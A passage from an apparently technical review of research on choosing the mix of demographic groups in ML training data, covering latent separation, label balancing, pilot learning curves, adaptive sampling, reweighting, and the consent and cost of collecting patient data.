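In the experiments with photographs and scans, some groups gained a lot from a larger share of the training data and others gained nothing. Knowing which group was harder often did not help predict which groups would gain. Most of those studies compared groups by only one or two attributes, such as sex. Alloula and colleagues looked for a pattern by running the same experiment on 19 pairs of groups in three datasets.

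### Eleven mixes for every pair of groups

The collections were MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays with or without fluid around the lungs), HAM10000 (malignant and benign skin lesions) and Civil Comments (toxic and harmless online comments). For each collection, the researchers trained a network on a random sample and then fine-tuned it on data from a pair of groups. The fine-tuning sets for each pair were all the same size, but one group's share rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. The researchers did nine training runs for each of the eleven mixes.

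They fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy against its share of the fine-tuning data, then averaged the two slopes. A slope of 0.05 means accuracy is 5 percentage points higher when a group supplies all of the fine-tuning data than when it supplies none. The slopes ranged from about 0 to 0.13. The table gives some of them in percentage points, for fine-tuning the whole network and for fine-tuning only its last layer.

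| Collection | Groups | Slope, whole network | Slope, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin images | Source of the image | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Skin images | Place on the body | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| Skin images | Sex | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Skin images | Age | 4.9 | −1.1 |
| Comments | Mention of sexual orientation | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Comments | Mention of race | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
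| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Age | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | White or non-white | −0.3 | −0.2 |

The researchers also split each collection at random, which should give a slope of zero. With the whole network, the slopes were 0.0 points for the X-rays, 0.8 for the comments and −1.0 for the skin images, so a slope of about one point in the last two collections may be due to chance.

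The slope also indicates how large an accuracy gap a developer can close by changing the mix. Suppose both groups' accuracies follow straight lines with the same slope. Raising the harder group's share from 50 to 100 percent then raises its accuracy by half the slope and lowers the other group's by the same amount, so changing a balanced mix can narrow the gap by at most the full slope. If a balanced mix left a 3-point gap between the sexes on skin images, a mix of about 76-24 in favor of the lower-scoring sex would close it. With the same starting gap on chest X-rays, fine-tuning on the lower-scoring sex alone would still leave a gap of 2.6 points.

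In this calculation, average accuracy never changes, because one group gains exactly what the other loses. This is a serious limit of assuming straight lines, because the mix with the highest average accuracy depends on how the learning curves bend. The curves do seem to bend. When the researchers looked only at the first and last tenth of the range, the effect on a group's loss was about twice as steep.

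They also tried the curved formula from Rolf and colleagues, but the estimates were too uncertain to use. One constant for the X-rays was estimated at 278, with a standard deviation of 647. The experiments can therefore show whether a group's share matters, but not which mix is best. Alloula and colleagues offer no method for finding the best mix and warn that a precise recommendation such as 35-65 would probably be unreliable.

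### Low accuracy and scarcity as predictors

The learning-curve argument supports giving the harder group more data only if that group's error falls faster as data is added. The researchers conclude that neither poor performance before fine-tuning nor rarity in the initial training data reliably predicts which groups benefit. When they split the X-ray patients by language, for instance, the smaller group made up only 12 percent of the data, but the slope was just 0.1 points.

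This challenges the practice of giving the harder group more data by default, but the detailed correlations count against it less than the conclusion suggests. A group's benefit was defined as how much its loss fell as its share of the training data rose. On skin images, benefit had almost no relation to starting accuracy (a correlation of 0.06 across 10 groups). On X-rays, groups with lower starting accuracy tended to benefit more (0.52 across 22 groups), and on comments this relation was very strong (0.93 across 12 groups).

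The result for comments is hard to interpret because changing a group's share of the training data also changes how many toxic comments the network is trained on. About 26 percent of the comments that mention race or sexual orientation are toxic, compared with 10 or 11 percent of those that don't. The balance of toxic and harmless comments within a group predicted benefit even better than starting accuracy did.

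For X-rays, starting accuracy explains only about a quarter of the variation in benefit. The test also pooled groups from different pairs, such as older patients and side-view images. A developer choosing a mix needs to know which of two groups in the same pair has the steeper curve, and can't learn that from the published correlations.

### Latent separation

Alloula and colleagues propose a different predictor, latent separation. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its last layer bases the prediction on that list. Latent separation is the distance between the representations of two groups whose members have the same label. If sick women and sick men have similar representations, what the last layer learns from one sex also works for the other, so it hardly matters which sex supplies the data.

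The researchers measured separation by the total variation distance, which is 0 if two groups have identical distributions and 1 if their distributions do not overlap. Suppose one number in the representation can be low, medium or high. Among sick women, it is low for 50 percent, medium for 30 percent and high for 20 percent. Among sick men, the figures are 30, 30 and 40 percent. The differences are 20, 0 and 20 points, and half of their sum is 20 points, so the distance is 0.20. The researchers sorted the values of each number into 50 ranges, calculated the distance for each number, and averaged the results.

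They also proved a theorem about two models that have the same representation but last layers trained on different mixes. If the total variation distance between the groups is at most e for each label, then

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2e + change in overall accuracy

where accuracy gives sick and healthy people equal weight. The proof is short. A last layer divides all possible representations into those it calls "diseased" and those it calls "healthy". Because the groups' distributions are so similar, the share of sick women on the correct side differs from the share of all sick patients on that side by at most e. The same is true of healthy women, and of men. Each group's accuracy is therefore within e of the model's overall accuracy. For two models, these differences add up to at most 2e, plus any difference in overall accuracy. (The first version of the paper, *Representation Invariance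 and Allocation*, gave a looser limit of 4e.)

If e is 0.03 and a new mix changes overall accuracy by 1 point, no group's accuracy can change by more than 7 points. In practice, the limit is too loose to be very useful. It was below 25 points for most groups of X-rays and comments and above 50 points for skin images, but fine-tuning the last layer changed accuracy by about 2 points at most.

The measured distances are also imprecise. Small samples exaggerate them, and even random halves of the skin images had a distance above 0.25. But measuring one number at a time can also miss a real separation. Suppose the first two numbers are either both high or both low in women, while in men one is always high and the other low. Each number can then have the same distribution in both sexes, so the measured distance is zero, even though the two together reveal everyone's sex.

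The reasoning behind the theorem also implies that if two groups' representations differ by at most e, a single model's accuracy for them can differ by at most e. A gap of 10 percentage points therefore requires a separation of at least 0.10. So where the theorem rules out a large benefit from changing the mix, the accuracy gap is also small.

More data may not help even when the separation is wide. If one group's X-rays are blurred, the network may represent its sick patients differently, but more blurred X-rays might add little. The mix can also matter when the separation is small, because changing it can raise or lower both groups' accuracy together. This can happen if the groups share a rule and one has noisier labels. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) makes a similar point in a different model, where data from either group can help both when they share a predictor.

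### Red digits and large digits

The clearest example uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The researchers colored the digits red or green and trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones. Color is irrelevant to this task, but the network has to recognize the individual digits, since learning that a 2 is even does not help it with an 8. The separation between digits below 5 and the other digits was 0.17. The separation between red and green digits was about half that, close to the value for random groups.

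Accuracy on red or green digits was roughly the same under every mix, even when all the fine-tuning data had the other color. Accuracy on small or large digits dropped sharply as that group's share of the data fell. The groups in both pairs were equally common, had equal shares of odd digits and started with the same accuracy, so none of these properties can explain why the mix mattered much more for size than for color. But because neither group in a pair was harder than the other, the example only shows when a group needs data of its own, not when it should supply more than half.

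### Separation in real data

In all three real collections, the mix tended to matter more for pairs of groups that the models separated more. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole network or trained it from scratch, the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. The skin images had only five pairs of groups, including the random split, so a correlation there must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. The pattern's recurrence across collections and training methods is better evidence than any single correlation.

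To test whether separation is one reason accuracy changes with the mix, researchers trained a chest X-ray network with a penalty for representing frontal and side views differently when the label was the same. In five pairs of groups that had been well separated, separation fell by about 13 percent, and the average change in accuracy across mixes fell from 1 point to zero.

This supports the hypothesis, but overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4 to 73.7 percent. Oddly, such a small reduction in separation removed the whole effect, so the penalty may have made the network less sensitive to the mix in some other way. The researchers call these results preliminary and did not propose the penalty as a remedy. It would be a poor one, because it removed a 1-point effect but lowered accuracy by almost 6 points.

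A more practical test used CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, two general-purpose radiology models each trained on more than a million images. Both models separated images most by imaging attributes such as view and scanner type, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. The researchers predicted that balancing the fine-tuning data by each attribute would matter in the same order. Balancing by view or scanner raised the groups' average accuracy by 2 to 3 points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. Across all attributes, the correlation between separation and sensitivity to the mix ranged from 0.60 to 0.95.

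A developer could measure separation this way before collecting new data. For attributes with low separation, Alloula and colleagues suggest spending the budget on more and better data overall. They also warn that people could misuse the finding to avoid collecting data from marginalized groups. Low separation between white and non-white patients, for example, does not rule out differences among the groups combined under "non-white".

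### When balancing labels within groups fails

A group's results can also suffer from a problem that no change in its share of the training data would fix. Schrouff and colleagues studied this for joint balancing, which makes each label equally common in every group.

They divide an input into a core part, which is related to the label but has no causal link to the group, and everything else. Joint balancing is guaranteed to work if two conditions hold in the original data:

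- Among people with the same label, the core part is independent of the group.
- Within each group, the rest of the input carries no information about the label or the core part.

The best model for the balanced data then relies only on the core part, and its error stays the same even if the link between group and label changes. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so balancing may work without them. The network must also learn a representation that separates the core part from the rest.

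The researchers altered MNIST digits and Amazon reviews to show how balancing can fail. The task was to tell small digits from large ones or helpful reviews from unhelpful ones. A patch of red or blue noise marked a digit's group, and altered spellings of common words marked a review's. In the test data, group and label were unrelated.

| Task | Training data | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
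|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, noise color linked to the label | Not balanced | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits, noise color linked to the label | Jointly balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Digits, with a second marker linked to the label | Jointly balanced | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Digits, noise color set by label and group together | Jointly balanced | 67.2% | 0.0% |
| Reviews | Only labels balanced | 55.8% | 9.2% |
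| Reviews | Jointly balanced | 58.3% | 39.9% |

Balancing worked well in the simplest case but failed when the images contained a second marker, a green cross whose position was also linked to the label. Chest drains may play the same role in X-rays, because a network can still use them as a clue to a collapsed lung after a developer has balanced sex and disease. Balancing also failed when a single feature, the noise color, depended on both group and label.

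A digit determines what its image looks like, but cause and effect are reversed for the reviews, where the text influences whether readers find a review helpful. Balancing helped the group of reviews with the worst results, but the model's accuracy was only 57.4 percent on reviews like those it had trained on, compared with 65.8 percent for the model with only the labels balanced.

Schrouff and colleagues also tested the CelebA hair-color task. Joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4 to 67.4 percent, still well below the overall accuracy of 83.9 percent. Further tests suggested that the remaining gap came from some other attribute also linked to hair color. In that case, more photographs of the worst-served group would help only if they weakened that link.

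### Why some studies still found a better mix

On the same hair-color task, Claucich and colleagues found that training on 80 percent men worked better than training on a balanced mix. This is compatible with the results on latent separation. The accuracy gap narrowed by 3.4 points as men's share rose by 30 points, a slope of at least 5.7 points on the scale used above, which is about the same as for sex in skin images. Nobody has reported the latent separation of women and men in the hair-color network, so it is unclear whether that separation would have predicted the effect.

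The networks also differed in what they had learned before the experiment. Claucich and colleagues started from a network that had learned general visual features but not the task. The chest X-ray network of Alloula and colleagues had already trained on about 33,000 X-rays, more than half of them from patients over 60, so it had some training on older patients even when the fine-tuning data included none. When the researchers trained networks from scratch, a group's share affected its loss up to ten times as much as when they fine-tuned only the last layer. The mix also mattered slightly more when the fine-tuning set was smaller. It seems to matter most when a network has had little other training on the task.

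The mix mattered in the label-noise simulation, as two of its conditions would suggest. The networks started from random values, and the two groups had to lie in at least partly different areas of the plane.

These results seem to weaken the CheXpert finding that a mix of 60 percent women works best. If the slope for sex in MIMIC-CXR applied to CheXpert, shifting the mix by 10 points would narrow the gap by less than 0.1 points. Even a slope ten times as steep would narrow it by only 0.8 points. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different collections and tasks. But Weng and colleagues found that models for chest X-rays often did no better on the sex that made up the majority of the training data, and chance remains a plausible explanation for the CheXpert result.

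The studies disagree less about overall accuracy. In the three real collections, overall accuracy typically varied by only 0.1 or 0.2 points across mixes when the researchers fine-tuned the last layer. The hair-color network gained 0.45 percent from its best mix. Pan and colleagues found that many unbalanced mixes come close to the balanced one.

Latent separation is also a single number for a pair of groups, so it cannot show which group should supply more data. In the heart scans that Lee and colleagues studied, Black people's score was 4.6 points higher when they supplied all of the training data than when they supplied none. For white people, for whom the task was harder, the difference was only 2.5 points. No measure of the distance between the two groups could have shown that one benefited more, because it would have been the same for both.

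## Methods for finding the mix on a new dataset

If latent separation suggests that the training mix matters, a developer still needs to know how each group's error responds to additional samples. The developer can learn this from a pilot sample or by testing the model during data collection. Developers who can't collect new data can still reweight their existing samples.

### Pilot samples

A developer can collect a small dataset, fit a learning curve for each group, and use the curves to choose the mix for a larger dataset. Rolf and colleagues first checked whether their learning-curve formula describes real data. For each of five datasets, they trained models on 124 combinations of group sizes, ten times each, and fitted the formula to the results.

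The fitted curves followed the main trends and differed between datasets. For photographs of animals and vehicles, a group's error depended almost entirely on its own samples. For skin images, younger patients benefited from images of older patients, but older patients benefited only from images of their own age group. For book reviews, income records and online-course records, the total number of samples seemed to matter more than the number from each group.

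Rolf and colleagues then tested the whole method on book reviews from the website Goodreads. The task was to predict a reviewer's star rating from the text, and the groups were reviews of history books and reviews of fantasy books. Each trial had five steps:

1. Draw a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each genre.
2. Train models on subsets of the pilot with different sizes and mixes, and measure the error for each genre on separate reviews.
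3. Fit a learning curve for each genre.
4. Use the curves to forecast both errors for a larger dataset, and choose the mix with the lowest forecast worst-group error.
5. Draw a new training set with that mix, train a model and test it.

Over ten trials, the chosen mix had a lower worst-group error on average than either a balanced mix or the genres' natural proportions at every dataset size, and its average error was no higher. This was possible because average error stays nearly the same across many mixes while each group's error changes.

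However, the recommended mix varied widely between pilots. The table shows the recommended share for one of the two genres and the share that was best when Rolf and colleagues tried every mix in steps of one percentage point.

| Size of the new training set | Lowest recommendation | Highest recommendation | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 4% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 5% | 6% |
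| 20,000 | 0.005% | 14% | 3% |
| 40,000 | 0.002% | 82% | 7% |

The best mixes were far from the 50-50 split a developer might assume. But at the largest size, a single pilot could have led the developer to almost any mix. Rolf and colleagues advise treating a pilot's result as one signal among many, especially if the new dataset will be much larger than the pilot.

The recommendations become less reliable at larger sizes because very different curves can fit the same pilot. Suppose a group's error is 30 percent with 625 samples and 20 percent with 2,500. One curve through these points is 5/√n_g plus a constant 10 percentage points, where n_g is the group's number of samples. Another has no constant and falls as n_g^(−0.29). With 1,250 samples, the two curves differ by only 0.4 points, which a pilot could easily miss. With 20,000 samples, they give errors of 13.5 and 10.9 percent, and the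 second curve predicts about twice as large a reduction in error from another 20,000 samples.

### Adaptive sampling

A developer can add samples in small batches and decide after each batch which group to sample next, instead of choosing a mix in advance. *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues, 2020) proposes the simplest rule, which is to sample the group that the current model serves worst. The developer measures each group's loss on a fixed comparison set, draws a new sample from the group with the highest loss, updates the model slightly, and repeats.

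Abernethy and colleagues prove that this method works for models such as logistic regression, whose loss is convex, which roughly means that training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The worst-group loss approaches the lowest value that any model of the same type can reach. One part of the remaining gap shrinks with the square root of the number of updates, and the other depends on the size of the smallest group's comparison set. The proof does not cover neural networks.

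In one test, the task was to predict whether diabetes patients would return to the hospital, using 101,766 records and five age groups. The rule improved results on held-out data for the two oldest groups compared with ordinary training. In two smaller tests, the loss of the worst-served group fell, but other groups' losses typically rose.

A developer who relies only on measured error can make a lasting mistake early on. If a group happens to do well on its first few test samples, it won't look like the worst-served group, so the developer stops sampling it and never finds out that the measurement was wrong. Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, therefore add a bonus to each group's measured error, which is larger for groups with fewer samples:

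score of a group = measured error + c/√n_g

The developer sets the constant c. The next sample comes from the group with the highest score, so a group with few samples gets sampled again even if its measured error is low.

Shekhar and colleagues prove that, for common types of classifier, a closely related version of the method has a worst-group error whose gap from the lowest possible value shrinks at a rate of about 1/√n, where n is the total number of samples. They also prove that no adaptive method can improve on this rate in general. They assume that a group's error always falls when its share rises, and that a classifier trained for one group does worse on every other group.

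One experiment tested the rule on two simulated groups, one with labels that were harder to separate, using a single linear classifier for both. In one version, worst-group accuracy was highest when the harder group supplied about 77 percent of the data. The rule with the bonus found this mix, while the rule without it often settled on a wrong one. In a gender classification task on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, accuracy was lowest for Asian faces, which made up only 14 percent of the collection. Adaptive sampling gave higher worst-group accuracy than using equal numbers from each ethnic group or keeping the collection's natural proportions.

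### When the worst-served group has stopped improving

Sampling the worst-served group is wasteful if more data cannot remove most of its error. Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest drawing some of the samples from the whole population instead. Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, propose avoiding it by tracking how quickly each group's results improve. After each batch, the developer estimates how much another batch from each group would improve a weighted average of the groups' results, and samples next from the group with the largest gain per dollar.

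Suppose two groups are equally common. The harder group's error is 1/√n_g plus 20 percentage points of irreducible error, and the easier group's is 4/√n_g. The developer starts with 400 samples from each, which gives errors of 25 and 20 percent, and can add 3,200 more in batches of 400.

| Rule for the next batch | Harder group's samples | Its error | Easier group's error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
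| Worst-served group | 3,600 | 21.7% | 20.0% | 20.8% |
| Worst-served group, but half of the draws from everyone | 2,800 | 21.9% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| Balanced mix | 2,000 | 22.2% | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Largest improvement | 1,200 | 22.9% | 7.6% | 15.2% |

A developer who always samples the worst-served group gives every batch to the harder group, because that group's error can never fall below 20 percent. Adding the bonus with c set to 0.1, the value Shekhar and colleagues used in their simulation, does not change this.

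A developer who follows the rate of improvement would give the first batch to the easier group, because it lowers that group's error by 5.9 points but would lower the harder group's by only 1.5. That developer ends up with a much lower average error, but the harder group's error is 1.2 points higher than if that group had received every batch. Sampling the worst-served group is still the right choice here for someone who cares only about the worst-group error.

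Shekhar and colleagues found a similar plateau when predicting income from census data. Worst-group accuracy approached 80.5 percent under every sampling method, because logistic regression can't do better than that on white men, even when trained on them alone. For such cases, they added a term that tracks whether a group's accuracy has been rising. In a simulation where one group could not improve much, the term raised the other group's accuracy by 4 points and left worst-group accuracy about the same.

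Cai and colleagues prove that their rule finds the best mix for a weighted average if two conditions hold. Each group's curve must flatten steadily as samples are added, and samples from one group must not change how useful samples from another are. The second condition holds if every group has its own model. In numerical experiments where this condition did not hold, the rule still came close to the best mix when the batches were small.

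An invented project to detect deforestation in satellite images of four countries illustrates the rule. Images from one country cost twice as much as the others, and images from another are only half as useful for improving results there. With the best mix, the developer spends the whole budget on the remaining two countries. Average performance on the example's scale is then 21.4, compared with 18.8 when each country supplies the same number of images. Performance falls in the expensive country but rises slightly in the country with the less useful images, which did worst under equal sampling, even though it now supplies none.

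A more realistic test used simulated genetic data to predict who would develop a disease. People of European and African descent had separate models, and Cai and colleagues measured each model by the average benefit of offering treatment to those at high risk. As a group's samples rose from 500 to 5,000, the benefit rose from 0.16 to 0.45 for people of European descent and from 1.69 to 2.31 for people of African descent. Sampling the worst-served group meant giving every additional sample to people of European descent, even after their curve had become almost flat. (The direction of this gap comes from the simulation's settings. Real genetic risk scores often do worse for people of African descent.)

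The rate of improvement is harder to measure than the error itself. In the last rounds of the example above, a batch lowers a group's error by about half a point, which is close to the chance variation in a test on several thousand people. Cai and colleagues fitted a line to each group's last five measurements and added random variation, so that one unlucky result would not permanently rule out a group.

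The rule can also fail if a group's curve is flat at first and drops later. The section on simulations described a network that might need 700 noisy samples before it learned a group's rule. A developer who started with 100 samples would see no improvement from the next batch and could stop adding samples from the group too early.

Wrong test labels can mislead all of these methods. They raise a group's measured error, so a developer who keeps sampling the group with the highest error might never stop. Abernethy and colleagues also warn that if the labels reflect bias, as medical diagnoses may, a model that matches them more closely will reproduce that bias.

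Liu and colleagues try to separate errors caused by noise from errors caused by a lack of data, without knowing which group each example belongs to. They train several models on overlapping parts of the data. For each example, they take the average error of the models that did not train on it and subtract the error of the combined prediction of the models that did. An ambiguous or mislabeled example should produce a high error in both cases, so the difference should be small. A large difference suggests that the example belongs to an underrepresented group.

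The method then trains a network to predict this as well as the label, which makes the network more uncertain about unusual examples. It chooses new examples to label where the network is most uncertain. In tests on income prediction and toxic comments, the method found more examples from rare groups and improved the trade-off between overall and worst-group accuracy. It depends on the models not memorizing wrong labels, because a memorized mistake would look like a lack of data.

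### Calculating a direction from one trained model

Adaptive sampling requires updating or retraining the model many times. Pan and colleagues instead use the results of a single model to calculate how to change the mix. They divide the data into four groups by label and attribute, which in a medical dataset could be sick women, healthy women, sick men and healthy men.

The developer first trains a model on the existing data and measures its accuracy for each of the four groups. The developer then finds the feature separability of the label and of the attribute, which is how far apart the two values of each lie relative to the spread of the data. Pan and colleagues choose the separabilities that would produce the four measured accuracies in their theoretical model, which has four Gaussian groups and a single linear classifier. For their bird photographs, separability was 2.1 for the kind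 of bird and 8.0 for the background, so the background was much easier to recognize.

From these values, the developer can calculate how a small change in each group's share would affect average accuracy. The result is a gradient, the direction in which accuracy rises fastest. The developer moves the mix a small step in that direction and repeats the calculation without training another model.

Pan and colleagues compared the gradient method with moving straight toward a balanced mix, using four datasets and three starting mixes. After 15 steps, the gradient method had higher worst-group accuracy in all twelve comparisons, by 1.4 to 12.2 points. But they chose starting mixes for which their theory predicted a clear advantage, so the typical benefit is probably smaller. They ran each comparison three times, and the difference in average accuracy was statistically significant in seven of the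 twelve.

Pan and colleagues also compared the gradient method with an adapted version of Rolf and colleagues' method, which adds samples to each group in turn, retrains the model, and measures the change. On the bird photographs, worst-group accuracy was 84.2 percent with the gradient method and 79.4 percent with the adapted one. The adapted method needed five training runs for each estimate, so Pan and colleagues updated its direction less often. The comparison covers only one dataset and one starting mix.

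Finding the exact best mix may not matter much, because many unbalanced mixes do about as well as the balanced one. On the bird photographs, the best tenth of the mixes Pan and colleagues tried had an average accuracy of 95.9 to 96.6 percent, compared with 95.3 percent for the balanced mix. A developer could therefore choose a mix with fewer samples from the groups that are hardest to recruit.

The method can help to weaken a misleading link between sex and disease, but it can't determine how much extra data from women or men would make up for a harder task, because the theoretical model assumes that sick and healthy people are equally easy to tell apart in both sexes. If half of each sex is sick, Pan and colleagues' equations give a classifier that ignores sex and is equally accurate for women and men, whatever their shares of the training data.

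The method's results also depend on the estimates of separability, which can be poor when the data are noisy. Pan and colleagues propose a simpler version that uses only whether each proportion should rise or fall. The simpler version's results did not change when they altered the estimates by 10 percent.

### Reweighting existing data

Importance weighting changes how much each existing sample counts during training. If women supply 1,000 of 10,000 images, a developer can count each image of a woman 5 times and each image of a man 0.56 times, so that both sexes have equal total weight.

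When a model is too simple to fit both groups, weighting the training examples can have the same effect as changing the mix. In the driving example from the background section, counting each city trip three times would change the app's single pace just as collecting more city trips would.

But weights can't add information about a group. The model still learns from the same 1,000 women, including any mistakes in their labels, and has no examples of women who differ from them. If losses vary equally among women and men, the weighted average loss is only as precise as an average over a balanced mix of 3,600 images. Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that if a group needs an unusually high weight, a developer could estimate the average loss more precisely by giving the group a larger share of the samples and a lower weight.

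In their experiments, importance weighting had little effect on the income and online-course datasets and increased the error on book reviews. For the two image datasets, they also tried group distributionally robust optimization (*group DRO*), the method from the background section that gives extra weight to the group with the highest loss.

Group DRO reduced the groups' errors more than importance weighting did, and sometimes reduced the average error too. Both methods helped most when one group was nearly absent from the training set, and helped less as the mix approached the best one for average error. Rolf and colleagues conclude that the methods help partly by making up for a poor mix, but neither helped as much as starting with the best mix.

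Group DRO has the same weakness as sampling the worst-served group, because a group with high irreducible error can end up with nearly all the weight. It also has little effect when a large network fits every training image almost perfectly, because the training loss is then close to zero for all groups.

An experiment by Pan and colleagues shows how little repeating samples can help. Their dataset had 9,000 bird photographs in four groups, one of which had only 28. To balance the groups, they repeated photographs until each group had 6,404, using each of the 28 about 229 times. Worst-group accuracy fell from 37.6 percent to 36.6 percent. It was 54.1 percent with a mix chosen by the gradient method, which used each of the 28 about 31 times.

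Another approach is to train a network on all the data and then retrain only its last layer on a small set, often with equal numbers from each group. Pan and colleagues cite a 2025 method called group-robust sample reweighting, which learns a weight for each example by estimating how that example influences the model's results. Its developers found that exact balance between groups is not always best. Pan and colleagues replaced the usual retraining set with an unbalanced one in this method and three similar ones, and worst-group accuracy on bird and celebrity photographs stayed about the same or improved.

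### Consent, cost and scarce patients

Patient data is harder to collect than book reviews because patients have to agree to take part. Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted collection can burden a group with surveillance or bypass its consent. A hospital that wants more scans of one ethnic group has to ask those patients for more of their time and data, and a CT scan done only for research also exposes them to radiation. Patients who agree may be healthier or live closer to the hospital than those who refuse, so a learning curve based on volunteers could be wrong for the rest of the group.

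Recruiting some groups may also cost more, for example because the hospital needs interpreters or has to cover travel. The developer should then compare how much each group's error falls per dollar, not per sample. In the learning-curve formula, this means dividing each group's term by the cost of a sample:

samples from a group ∝ (prevalence × s_g² / cost)^(1/(p+1))

In the worked example from the section on learning curves, the harder group should supply 61 percent of the samples to minimize average error. If its samples cost twice as much as the other group's, that share falls to 50 percent. The share that minimizes worst-group error is still 80 percent, but a budget that would have bought 10,000 samples at the lower price buys only 5,556 in that mix, which raises the worst-group error from 11.2 to 15.0 percent.

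Some datasets have too few patients for these methods. The pilot for the Goodreads experiment used 5,000 reviews, while the brain-scan study by Petersen and colleagues had only 379 people for training and tuning. The adaptive method of Shekhar and colleagues also sets aside half of all samples to measure error, which leaves little training data for a group with only a few dozen patients.

If no more patients are available from a group, a developer can raise its share only by discarding data from others. Suppose the worked example has 1,000 samples from the harder group and 9,000 from the easier one. To give the harder group its 61 percent share, the developer could keep only about 640 of the easier group's samples. The easier group's error would rise from 5.3 to 19.8 percent, and the harder group's would stay at 31.6 percent. Discarding data could help the harder group only if the easier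 group's samples were biasing a shared model toward a rule that is wrong for that group, and reweighting could reduce that bias without losing any data.

These limits are less severe if a hospital already has the images and the patients' permission to use them, and only needs doctors to label them. Cai and colleagues intended adaptive sampling for this kind of project, since people can label images in batches and the developer can choose the next batch after seeing the results. But the developer can choose only among patients who have already come to the hospital. According to Cai and colleagues, 78 percent of participants in studies that link genes to disease have European ancestry and 2 percent have African ancestry, so a developer who draws on such data will run out of people of African ancestry first.
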